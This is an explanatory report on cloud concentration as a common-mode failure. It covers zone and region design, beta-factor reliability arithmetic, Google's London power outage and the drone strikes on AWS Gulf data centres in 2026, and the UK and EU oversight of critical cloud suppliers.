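# Cloud Concentration and Shared Outages as a Common-Mode Failure

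## How clouds are divided, and why separate parts fail together

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network from a company that owns the machines. A company that rents them out at very large scale is called a hyperscale provider. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and banks, hospitals, government offices and AI companies all run on them. Cloud concentration is the dependence of many organisations on these few providers. It matters most when a fault inside one provider stops hundreds of otherwise unrelated organisations. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail from one shared cause, and a common-mode failure when those parts also fail in the same way.

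Seven episodes at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026 ranged from a power loss in one part of Google's London cloud to faults that affected customers worldwide, and included failures inside a shared AI service. They are relevant to the AI safety question of whether anyone could contain a problem that started in computing that many organisations share for AI. Outages are good evidence of how loss of service spreads, but an outage alone does not show how an AI system's control over machines might spread.

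### Zones, regions and planes

The basic product of a hyperscale provider is the virtual server, a share of a physical machine that behaves for the customer like a whole one. The provider also sells storage, databases, login systems and, more recently, access to AI models. It sells Domain Name System (DNS) services too, which turn a web address into the numerical address of a machine. Customers never see the building their servers are in, so the provider divides its cloud into nested parts to let them know which machines are likely to fail together.

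*AWS Fault Isolation Boundaries* (AWS, 2024) defines an availability zone as one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. Zones in the same region are far enough apart that a flood or fire should reach only one of them, but they are within about 100 kilometres of each other, so a database can write each change to two zones at once within a few milliseconds. AWS also staggers software updates across zones, because a bad update could otherwise disable several at once. A region is a group of zones in one geographic area, with at least three zones at AWS. AWS keeps regions separate from one another too, with some important exceptions. Google and Microsoft use "zone" and "region" in much the same sense.

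Amazon chose to keep its AWS regions separate, so data in one region stays there unless the customer copies it. When planning the second region, in Ireland, its engineers considered a seamless global network in which customers could read and change the same stored data from either side of the Atlantic (All Things Distributed, *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, 2018). That would have been convenient for customers, but it would also have let a fault in one region spread to the other.

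Another division, which cuts across the geographic one, is between the control plane and the data plane. The control plane is the set of systems that create, change, authorise and route computing resources. The data plane does the customer's work once those resources exist. To start a virtual server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, attach a network connection and a disk, and issue credentials. After that, the server runs in the data plane and no longer needs the control plane. Control planes have more components than data planes, and AWS expects them to fail more often. The bank Capital One gives an example in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*: a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over several servers, should keep working with its current settings even if the screen for changing them is down.

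Static stability is the ability to keep working unchanged while the control plane is down, and it requires paying for spare capacity. Suppose a service needs six servers and runs two in each of three zones. If a zone fails, only four servers remain, and the customer must ask the control plane for two more just when many other customers are also asking. The statically stable design in the AWS example runs three servers in each zone from the start, so six remain after a zone fails and nobody has to change anything. The customer pays for nine servers all year instead of six, which is 50% more.

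### One card payment

A single card payment in a shop can depend on many of these parts. Monzo, a British bank that runs its main systems on AWS, has described the path a payment takes. Mastercard sends the request to equipment in Monzo's own data centres, and from there it goes to a small "edge" service in the cloud that only receives such requests and passes them on. A processing service then decides whether to approve the payment by checking whether the account is open, whether the card is frozen and whether there is enough money. It relies on platform services, such as databases and queues, that the rest of the bank also uses. The reply then goes back to Mastercard.

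Each cloud step depends on other systems. The services use some form of directory to find each other, a login system to verify permissions, and a database, which may itself be the cloud provider's product, to look up the balance. The bank can run copies of its own services in three zones, but it cannot do the same for a regional login system that it rents.

Suppose the bank also buys a fraud score for each payment from a specialist firm that rents its servers in the same AWS region. A failure of that region would disrupt both the bank's AWS services and the fraud firm, even though AWS and the firm look like separate risks on the bank's list of suppliers. Moving the bank's own software to another cloud would not fully solve the problem if that software still had to wait for the firm's score.

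*Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (Kashaf, Zarate and Wang, 2018) traced one such chain from Netflix to the security company Symantec, which confirmed that Netflix's digital certificates were still valid, and from Symantec to Verisign, which ran Symantec's DNS. Across the 100,000 most popular web services, counting indirect links raised the number that relied exclusively on certain popular providers, in some cases tenfold. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) found that about 30% of content delivery networks, the companies that keep copies of web pages close to readers, depended on another firm's DNS. But in its smaller sample of 500 leading sites per country, counting indirect links added only 26 websites to those already dependent on outside DNS. Because the effect of indirect dependence varies so widely, a firm has to trace its own chain to learn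 how exposed it is.

A company often can't tell whether its cloud providers depend on the same supplier. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) describes a company that stores its data with two providers for safety, unaware that both get their network connection from a third. Because the contracts are confidential, the company learns of the link only when both copies disappear together. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes the same argument about foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other firms build their products. If the financial sector builds on a handful of these models, it acquires a dependency that no single firm can see, or remove with its own controls.

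### Why market share is a poor measure of dependence

The usual measure of concentration is the share of spending. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the analysts Synergy Research Group that AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of the $168 billion world market in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier the shares were 29%, 20% and 13%. Their combined share fell from 62% to 61% while the market grew by 55%, so the change was mostly among the three. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, the figures cover rented infrastructure, software platforms and hosted private clouds. They leave out finished software such as office email.

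How much an organization spends on cloud services can differ widely from how much it depends on them. A company that trains AI models may spend a fortune on computing that could stop for a day without much harm, while a hospital may pay very little for the login service its doctors need to open records. British financial authorities seem to have had something like this in mind when they drew up a list of "critical third parties", outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system. *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (FCA, 2026) reports that the Treasury put four companies on the list in July 2026: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Alibaba is not on the list, though it and Oracle each have 4% of world cloud spending.

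Market share figures also leave out the systems that supposedly separate regions share. AWS runs the control plane of its login and permissions service in a single region, Northern Virginia (us-east-1), along with the control planes for its public DNS and its content delivery network. If these fail, a customer whose servers are all in Frankfurt can still use its existing permissions and DNS records, because each region has its own data plane for permissions and the DNS data plane is global. But the customer cannot grant a new permission or point its web address at different machines. It may also be unable to create a new load balancer or database in Frankfurt, because creating one involves writing a DNS record. People make these kinds of changes in an emergency, and AWS advises customers to build recovery plans that don't require them.

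Zones within the same region share even more. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, points out that they isolate faults in power and hardware but share regional control systems, DNS and login. A customer in three zones therefore still depends on one control system for some purposes, even though each zone has its own power supply.

On 2 April 2026, Microsoft's office suite, Microsoft 365, became unreachable for a little over an hour. Hicks and Collins, who analyse outages for Cisco's monitoring service ThousandEyes, saw simultaneous failures from London to Tokyo and Mumbai (*Why Localized Failures Go Global*, 2026). The faulty equipment was in Microsoft's Central US region, and Microsoft described the impact as largely local to it. Users everywhere could connect and log in, but then got no answer, because requests from all over the world passed through the same component, a dependency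 that revenue figures would not show. Hicks and Collins conclude that the reach of a failure depends on what relies on the broken part, regardless of where that part is.

Customers also cluster in particular regions. AWS lists public summaries for 18 major incidents from 2011 to October 2025, and 11 of them name Northern Virginia or US East in their titles. This is better evidence that the region is crowded than that it is unusually fragile, because AWS publishes a summary only when the impact is broad, and a fault in a crowded region is more likely to qualify. Computer Weekly reported that the region's failure in October 2025 affected Lloyds Bank and the British tax office.

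The companies rank differently when compared by the share of their reported failures that spanned several regions. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) found that this share was 45% for Azure, 35% for Google and 11% for Amazon. By this measure, Amazon, the provider with the most revenue, looks the best divided. The data are old and depend on what each company chooses to report and how it words its notices, so the ranking is less reliable than the general finding that all three had failures that crossed regions.

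### Shared causes and cascades

Separate parts can fail together in two ways. In a common-cause failure, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it, multiple components fail from shared root causes. In a cascading failure, one component fails first and overloads or disables the next. Either kind can take down several copies of a cloud service at once, as *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) notes.

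The servers in three zones show the difference. With two servers per zone and no spare capacity, losing one zone leaves each surviving server with one and a half times its normal load. If the servers can't carry that, they start to fail, and each failure adds load to those still running. This cascade takes time, and spare capacity prevents it. With three servers per zone, the six left after losing a zone can carry the full load, so no cascade starts. But if someone sends the same faulty setting to all nine servers, they stop together, including the three spares, because extra copies don't protect against a fault that affects every copy.

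*Algorithms for Replica Placement in High-Availability Storage* (2015), a study of where to keep copies of data, models dependence by giving each component v a threshold ℓ(v). The component fails once at least ℓ(v) of the components it relies on have failed. A server with one power feed has a threshold of one, while a server that can run on either of two feeds has a threshold of two and survives the loss of the first. The paper also gives the example of a network switch that serves several racks of machines. When the switch fails, every copy of the data on those racks becomes unreachable. This can be described as a failure that spreads from the switch or as a single cause shared by all the racks. Real outages often fit both descriptions, and many begin with a shared cause and continue as a cascade.

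The same paper quotes a year-long study of Google's own storage systems, which found that the tendency of machines to fail together contributed more to unavailability than any other factor.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met this problem early, because a reactor's three emergency pumps add little safety if one fault can stop them all. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guideline on modelling such failures to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The beta-factor model is the simplest of the widely used methods. In a literature review from Mälardalen University in Sweden, Punnekkat and co-authors attribute its popularity to its inclusion in IEC 61508, a cross-industry safety standard.

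The model needs two numbers. Let q be the probability that one component is down at a given moment. Let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause and strike all copies at once. Then the probability of a shared failure is βq, and each copy also has a probability (1 − β)q of failing by itself. For two copies,

P(both down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term is the shared failure and the second is the coincidence of two separate ones. (The formula ignores a tiny overlap between them.)

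If two zones are each unavailable with probability q = 0.001, each is down for nearly nine hours a year. If they fail independently (β = 0), both are down at once with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1), the shared term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the coincidence term is 0.0009 squared, which is less than a millionth. The probability that both are down is then about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times the independent figure.

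| Zones | All down, independent | Time per year | All down, β = 0.1 | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 8.8 hours | 0.001 | 8.8 hours |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 32 seconds | 0.000101 | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.03 seconds | 0.000100 | 53 minutes |

Adding a third zone saves the customer only about 25 seconds of downtime a year, because it removes the risk of independent failures coinciding, which was already small. Halving β, the fraction of failures that are shared, to 0.05 would save about 26 minutes. Even if only one failure in a thousand is shared, the shared risk equals the whole independent risk and so doubles the total. Anyone who promises that two such zones will have only a one-in-a-million chance of being down together is therefore also promising that fewer than one failure in a thousand will be shared.

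These numbers are illustrative, since neither q nor β comes from measurements of any provider's zones. The model is also crude, at least in assuming that a shared failure strikes every copy or none. It cannot represent a bad update that reaches two of three zones before someone stops it. Rausand and Lundteigen also cover more elaborate models, including the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock may hit some copies and spare others. A better model would raise or lower the 53 minutes, but the result would not fall back to 32 seconds unless shared failures were extremely rare.

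The goal is therefore to lower β, and Monzo has done this unusually thoroughly. It keeps a small backup bank on Google Cloud, with separately written software for the most important tasks, at about 1% of the cost of running its main platform. Its engineers think a bug in their own software is at least as likely to stop the bank as an outage at a cloud provider. A copy of the same program in another company's data centre would share that bug. Separately written software on a different cloud lowers β for both bugs and provider outages.

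### A hundred firms on one system

The beta-factor model describes one customer with several copies of a system. For an economy, the case of many customers with one supplier is more informative. Suppose 100 firms each run on their own system, and each system fails independently and is down 0.1% of the time. All the firms then move to one shared system, which is also down 0.1% of the time.

The expected number of firms down at any moment is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in both cases, and no single firm notices a difference in its yearly record. But the failures are grouped differently. On separate systems, at least one firm is down about 9.5% of the time, while five or more are down together for only about two seconds a year. The chance that all 100 are down at once is 0.001¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁰. On the shared system, all 100 firms are down together for nearly nine hours a year, and none are down the other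 99.9% of the time. Real firms fall between these extremes, since a few would have a working backup elsewhere and others would share a supplier without knowing it.

Suppose next that the shared provider has half the downtime each firm had on its own, which is plausible for a company that does nothing else. The average number of firms down at any moment also halves, but all 100 are still down together for more than four hours a year, which would practically never happen on separate systems. Concentration can therefore reduce average downtime while making the worst outages larger, and a firm that looks only at its own record will see just the improvement.

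Whether that trade does net harm depends on how fast the damage grows with the number of firms affected. If one bank's cards stop working, its customers can pay with another bank's card, unless every bank's cards have stopped. Suppose, as a rough guess, that damage grows with the square of the number of firms down. Then the shared system in the example has to be about 90 times as reliable as the separate ones to do no more harm than they do, which means about six minutes of downtime a year. If damage grows only in proportion to the number of firms down, any improvement in reliability reduces the harm. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) cites a formal model from 2022 that is consistent with the steeper assumption. In that model, cloud providers must be significantly more resilient than individual firms before outsourcing makes the financial system as a whole more resilient. Insurers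 face the same problem with floods and storms, so they avoid covering too many houses in one valley. An insurer of the 100 firms would expect the same claims in an average year under either arrangement, but with the shared system it would have to be able to pay all 100 firms on the same day.

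## Google Cloud London, October 2026: one zone loses power

Google's London cloud region, europe-west2, has three availability zones, called a, b and c. At 06:53 on Tuesday 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed outside the data centre that serves zone b, and about seven minutes later the zone lost power. Zones a and c kept power, but some customers there had errors too, and several British banks reported trouble that morning. Google Cloud's incident report, *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), explains in detail why the disruption spread beyond zone b.

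### Why the generators did not start

The site has two independent electricity feeds, A and B, and normally either can carry the whole load. If both fail, diesel generators take over, and batteries supply power for about five minutes while the generators start. The site also has a standby grid connection, which staff have to switch in by hand.

On 14 October a quarterly generator test had revealed problems, and technicians had opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs. The building was therefore running on feed A alone when the cable fault cut off that feed.

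A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that monitors the supply, was supposed to start the generators. Its voltage sensors were on the grid side of the breakers, where feed B was still live, although its open breaker kept that power from reaching the building. The controller therefore registered a healthy supply and never sent the start signal. A standby controller ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so it failed in the same way. In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this fault.

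Staff then tried to switch the load remotely, but the same voltage reading blocked the command. They turned to the standby connection, but the batteries ran out before they could finish. Power from the standby source returned at 07:54 and reached the data halls at 08:20.

The halls had no power for about 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted more than six hours. Much of the extra time was spent recovering storage. A very large number of disks had lost power without a proper shutdown, and engineers held back other services while the disks recovered, because restarting too early could have lost customers' data. Engineers began letting traffic back into the zone at 11:45, and by 13:08 over 99% of virtual servers were healthy. A customer who plans for a power cut of about an hour should probably plan for an outage several times as long.

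Google has since changed the controllers to check the position of the breakers as well as the voltage. It also froze planned maintenance at sites with a similar layout and set a deadline of 15 November to check the controllers at those sites worldwide. This was a sensible precaution because data centres in different countries may well have the same wiring design, even though their power supplies are separate.

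Small electrical faults have caused long outages elsewhere. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop tripped a breaker at a site in Google's Netherlands region, and the resulting cooling failure interrupted three services for nearly 15 hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Google also lost cooling in London in July 2022, when several redundant systems failed at the same time (Google Cloud, *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability*, 2022).

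### Six hours or nearly eight

Published durations differ because they cover the time between different events. Google's final figure of 6 hours 8 minutes runs from 07:00, when the batteries gave out, to 13:08, when most customers' work had recovered. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud's London Region* (2026) gives 7 hours 52 minutes, based on Google's public status record, which runs from 07:08 to 15:00, when Google closed the incident.

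The shorter figure is the better measure of the main disruption, but some customers waited longer than either. Kubernetes Engine, Google's service for running packaged applications, took 7 hours 34 minutes to recover fully, and a few databases did not come back until 19:00.

The count of 38 affected products comes from the live status page, Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). The final report lists 40, after Google removed one product and added three, including Looker Studio, which the status page had described as unaffected. Neither count is a good measure of severity, because five of the entries are versions of one product family, Memorystore, and another is Bigtable, a database that behaved as designed.

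At first, customers had to work out much of this for themselves. Google's monitoring alerted its engineers at 07:04, but Google didn't post the first notice on its public status page until 09:35, more than two and a half hours after the zone went down, and that notice offered no workaround. At 10:24 Google advised customers to move work to another zone or region, which many had already tried. Google has promised to automate such notices.

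### Who was hit

Revolut, a digital bank, had the most visible trouble. *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the bank confirmed problems with card payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, trading and sign-ins, and said that customers' money and data were safe. Its quoted statements did not name Google. The evidence linking its problems to Google comes mainly from an unnamed source close to the matter, cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Power Outage Hits Google Cloud Services, Disrupting UK Banks* (2026), and from a similar report by Reuters.

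There is less evidence for most of the other organisations. Many appeared in the news because of Downdetector, a website that collects reports of faults, mostly from users. A spike there shows that people had trouble with a service, but not why. The table draws on Ingham, KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, which carries the Reuters account, and ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026), from the Associated Press.

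| Organisation | Trouble on 20 October | Link to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Revolut | Payments, transfers, cash withdrawals, trading, sign-ins | Strong, though from unnamed sources |
| Lloyds and Halifax | Some online services; Lloyds' app stayed up | Probable from the timing; Lloyds did not name Google |
| HSBC | Some customers could not reach services | Probable from the timing; HSBC did not name Google |
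| Royal Mail | Website and app, by user reports; no effect on deliveries | Possible |
| Rightmove, DPD, NHS England | User reports only | Possible; none replied to Reuters at once |
| Courts' video platform | Problems with a system used for remote hearings | Unclear |
| ING Germany | Website and app | The bank saw no sign of an outside cause |

The evidence that the outage affected hospitals is weak. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists courts and hospitals among those affected, but reports from the day establish only that users complained about NHS England and that the courts' video system had a fault of unknown cause. Neither is evidence that a hospital lost a system it needed to treat patients.

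Revolut's status page also showed 27 services in Singapore as only partly available, according to EconoTimes, although Google found no impact outside its London region. Revolut's customers in Singapore may depend on systems that run in London. Nobody has confirmed this, but EconoTimes notes that Revolut has described Google as supporting its international operations. If they do, a cable fault in Britain interfered with card payments in Asia while Google's data centres there were working normally.

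### Why two working zones were not enough

A customer who keeps copies in the other two zones, and has enough capacity there, should be able to survive losing one zone of three. Some of Google's own services did. Dataflow, which processes data in bulk, began sending new batch jobs away from the failed zone within about a minute. Bigtable switched to copies in other zones for customers who had set them up.

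Many customers, however, had work that existed only in zone b. A virtual server runs in one zone, and so does a basic database without a standby. Customers are responsible for arranging a replacement elsewhere, and Google's report describes the loss of these resources as "working within the design". That is a fair description of what Google sells, but some of the damage occurred because customers had chosen to rely on one zone, or had done so without knowing it.

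Other customers had paid for a second copy of their database in another zone, but for up to two hours they were little better off than customers without one. They used the highly available version of Cloud SQL, Google's managed database service, which keeps data on a regional disk with a copy in each of two zones. When the power went, Cloud SQL immediately tried to move these databases to their second zone, but this worked only where the regional disk had not failed. Google says the zone went down in an unusual sequence, and it is looking for extra signals so that the disk system can recognise such a failure next time. Most of the stuck databases recovered by 09:00, soon after zone b began to come back.

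AlloyDB, another database service, was slow for a different reason. The notice that should have triggered the switch arrived up to 95 minutes late. About 4% of AlloyDB's regional databases then stalled, and engineers had to recover them by hand.

Apigee X, which manages the connections between companies' software, stores three copies of its data and needs at least two to keep working. With one copy in each zone, it keeps working if any one zone fails. But a scheduling error had put two copies in zone b for some customers, so losing that zone left them with only one. Errors continued for 7 hours 19 minutes. These customers' data was nominally spread across the region, and they would not have noticed the mistake during normal operation.

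Some regional control systems also depended on zone b, the zone that failed. They sent requests to components there that held information about customers' resources, and waited but got no reply. This slowed work in zones a and c until engineers routed requests around zone b. Google called this a degraded state, not a complete loss of the regional control plane.

The remaining problem was a shortage of capacity in zones a and c, which filled up when databases, queries and servers all moved there at about the same time. Some customers who asked for replacement servers could not get them, and Google gave priority to those who had reserved capacity in advance. This is a good argument for static stability, because customers who already had enough servers running in the two surviving zones did not need to request more.

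Attempts to limit the load could also spread the trouble. BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, throttled requests too broadly, so about 1% of requests failed for some customers who had no connection with zone b. Looker, a reporting tool, was disrupted because it relies on both Kubernetes Engine and Cloud SQL. About 45% of its installations stopped responding at first. Restarts cut that to 15% within two hours, but problems in the Kubernetes control plane then pushed it back up to 35%.

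These mechanisms are all well established for Google's products, but none has been established for a particular bank. Google's report names no customers, and the banks' statements that day did not describe how they had arranged their systems. Revolut's services in Singapore were partly available and Lloyds' app stayed up, which suggests that neither company had everything in zone b. But partial failures could have come from single-zone components, a stuck database, a full neighbouring zone or an outside supplier with any of those problems. Some banks may simply have failed to buy a second zone, but the public evidence doesn't show that.

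### What financial regulators can demand

A British bank remains responsible for the services it buys from suppliers, and since March 2025 it has had to show that it can keep disruption to its important services within limits it has set. But it cannot easily inspect a supplier's generator controls or find out how many other banks use the same zone. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets regulators oversee a supplier directly once the Treasury has designated it as a critical third party.

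The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee the services the company sells to financial firms. Under their rules, a designated company must map the technology, people and suppliers behind those services, test them against severe but plausible disruptions, and report serious incidents. The regulators can demand information, commission an expert review and order the company to take or stop an action. If it disobeys, they can censure it publicly or restrict its business with financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

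The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers both financial firms and their technology suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their suppliers, plan how they would leave the important ones and report major incidents. One of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities leads oversight of each supplier that the EU designates as critical. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't.

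Under DORA, a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for at most six months. A supplier can't be fined for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their contracts with it.

The four companies on the British list (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) are among the 19 on the EU's first list, published in November 2025. The EU list also includes IBM, SAP, telecoms operators, consultancies and firms that own data centres. The data centre owners are relevant here because the London failure began in a building's electrical equipment, not in cloud software.

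The British authorities said little publicly on the day. KSL reported that an FCA spokesperson told Reuters the regulator was aware of the incident and was "engaging with them and affected firms to understand the impact". EconoTimes dates Google's designation to 13 July, only 14 weeks before the outage. The rules give a company 12 months from designation to map its dependencies, so Google had until July 2027, and it would be unfair to count the outage as a failure of the regime.

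The London report makes a reasonable case for designation. Google found the misplaced Apigee copies by auditing its systems after the outage, and it now plans more tests of how whole clusters recover from a sudden loss of power. A regulator with the right to ask for such tests might have had them done earlier. No single bank could have insisted on them, and a bank that learned of a weakness would have no reason to warn its competitors. The Treasury was also under political pressure to designate providers. In October 2025, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why it had not yet designated Amazon, more than two years after Parliament created the power to do so.

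One objection to designation is that it could make banks complacent if they treat a supervised supplier as a safe one. The British rules try to prevent this by forbidding companies to present designation as an official endorsement. Banks may still draw that conclusion themselves, which would increase concentration. Large providers can also afford compliance more easily than small ones, although only companies already important to the financial system have to comply.

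The sanctions are another weak point. Barring Google Cloud from serving banks would cause the disruption that the regime exists to prevent, so the threat is hard to believe. In practice the regulators will have to rely on information, publicity and orders to fix specific faults. That may be enough for a fault like a controller that ignores the position of a breaker, which Google had every reason to fix once it knew. It is less likely to work where the remedy is expensive, such as keeping enough idle capacity in every zone to absorb the loss of another.

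Both regimes are also limited to the financial system. A supplier's repairs would help all its customers, but the financial regulators have no mandate to ask how a failure would affect the courts, the post or the health service.

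## AWS in the Gulf, March 2026: several data centres struck by drones

In March 2026, Iranian drones disabled two of the three zones in AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one zone of its region in Bahrain. In London seven months later, one zone failed and the other two kept running. Iran was retaliating for a joint US and Israeli military campaign, and it attacked Gulf states that host American bases. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud before.

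### What the drones hit

According to an AWS customer notice copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), objects struck a data centre in the first UAE zone, mec1-az2, at about 12:30 UTC on Sunday 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, which left the building without a backup supply.

For the next 17 hours the failure was limited to one zone, and the design mostly worked. S3, AWS's main storage service, can keep running without one zone, and it did. AWS told customers that evening that anyone running copies in several zones was unaffected, although some customers had trouble assigning network addresses in the healthy zones too.

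At about 06:00 on Monday a second zone, mec1-az3, lost power. S3 and the console customers use to manage their resources began to fail. Nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, mec1-az1, where existing servers still ran. Cyber Security News counted 109 affected AWS services at the peak, 25 of them fully disrupted. Trouble in Bahrain began at almost the same time. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), which reproduces AWS's notices, shows the first one about a Bahrain zone at 05:56, three minutes before the notice of new errors in the UAE.

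(RUSI puts the two UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March and the Bahrain damage later that morning. AWS's times are probably more reliable, and MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) converts the first one to 16:30 in the UAE.)

AWS at first described the disruption as a localised power issue. The Stack noted that nearly 36 hours passed between AWS's first notice and its statement that drones were the cause. Drones had hit two facilities in the UAE directly, and another had come down close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. AWS does not disclose how many data centres each zone contains, but one damaged building was apparently enough to disable a zone.

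*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) dates a second disruption of AWS's Bahrain region from drone activity to 23 March. On 2 April, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there. AWS later wrote that the region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April. The reported strike probably caused that failure, though AWS gave no exact date.

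| Date in 2026 | UAE region (three zones) | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First zone loses power after a strike and fire | Working |
| 2 March | Second zone loses power | One zone loses power |
| 23 March | Still impaired | Second disruption |
| April | Still impaired | Second zone fails; region unavailable |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region |

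### Why separate zones failed together

AWS keeps its zones far enough apart that most fires and floods would affect only one, but that distance makes little difference to a drone that can fly across the Gulf. AWS's physical security doesn't help much either, since its guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders, as *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) points out.

An attacker can also choose what to hit next. An accidental fire in one zone leaves the chance of a fire in the next about the same, but a successful strike raises the chance of another, because the attacker has shown both the means and the intention. The earlier example's figure of 32 seconds a year with two zones out together assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply when someone is aiming at both.

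Iran probably hit the UAE data centres deliberately. RUSI considers this highly likely, because the drones could easily hit a target that large and Iran had been striking other targets fairly precisely. The Iranian news agency Tasnim then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the US military. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether these particular buildings did any military work. A bank renting servers there would not have known either, because providers don't publish lists of their clients or of where each client's work runs.

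Given Tasnim's list, a customer also gains less by splitting its work between two American providers in the same country. Splitting would still protect it from a bug at one of them, but both could be targets in the same war. A second region can also be too close. AWS has separate regions in Bahrain and the UAE, but the war reached both within a day. Its only other region in the Middle East is in Israel, which was a combatant.

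Covering the loss of a second zone in the same region is expensive. The service in the earlier example needs six servers and runs nine, three per zone, so that it can lose any one zone. To survive losing any two, it would have to run six in each zone, or 18 in all. Keeping the original nine and adding six in a distant region takes only 15, and it covers the loss of the whole region. If the servers needed S3, the 18-server design would still fail after losing two zones, a weakness the 15-server design avoids.

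### Who lost service

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) had the most serious disruption of the banks that reported problems. Its mobile app and contact centre stopped working, and it sent customers with urgent transactions to its branches. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* notes that the branches were little use to the many manual workers who depend on their phones to collect wages and send money home. Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic and First Abu Dhabi Bank had temporary interruptions, according to The National (2026).

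ADCB blamed a region-wide IT disruption and, as The News observed, did not directly link the disruption to AWS. The timing and the UAE central bank's later actions still make the link fairly convincing.

The payment firms Alaan and Hubpay, the trading app Sarwa and the delivery companies Careem and Talabat also had outages or slower service. Careem was fully running again by Tuesday 3 March, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. ADCB's app was still down when EnterpriseAM, a business news site that had also gone offline, listed the services that had recovered.

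The organisations named in these accounts are banks and businesses, so there is much less evidence about public services. Governments themselves may not have known the full effects on those services. RUSI argues that most states do not know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud facilities.

### Moving out in a hurry

AWS's advice changed as the damage spread. On Sunday it recommended the other zones in the UAE. That is the right advice after an ordinary fire, but anyone who picked mec1-az3 had to move again the next morning. On Monday it recommended another region, ideally in Europe. By Tuesday it was strongly urging customers to move their workloads out of the Middle East, to Europe, the United States or Asia Pacific.

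Customers' ability to follow this advice depended mostly on whether they already had a copy of their data elsewhere, since it was late to start making one after the second strike. By 3 March customers could store new files in S3 in the UAE and read them back, but attempts to read older files still often failed, and AWS expected to restore full access to those only after repairing the buildings. The console and command-line tools needed to organise a move were also disrupted, so AWS prioritised restoring tools for backup and migration. EnterpriseAM got its website back by moving to another AWS location and restoring the missing data by hand from its own local systems.

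Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the second zone, and AWS says most of them left in that time. The UAE losses were 17 hours apart, which is not long for a company that has never rehearsed a move between regions. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the UAE losses as simultaneous, which is a little too strong.

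A company that has its data in the new region still has to set up servers, network settings and permissions there, and then send its users to the new address. It may also have to compete with other customers for servers. Within about five hours of the first strike, AWS warned that demand in the two healthy UAE zones was making some types of server slow or hard to get. It is unclear whether distant regions ran short. AWS mentioned no shortage there in its public notices, but from 3 March it sent its updates directly to affected customers.

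Moving a service to a neighbouring region keeps delays short for local users, but that region may be failing too. Kong, which sells software for managing connections between programs, tried to move its Middle East service from the UAE to the undamaged zones in Bahrain, but critical AWS services there were not responding either, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Later that day, Kong's engineers set up a read-only control plane, so customers could fetch their existing settings but not change them.

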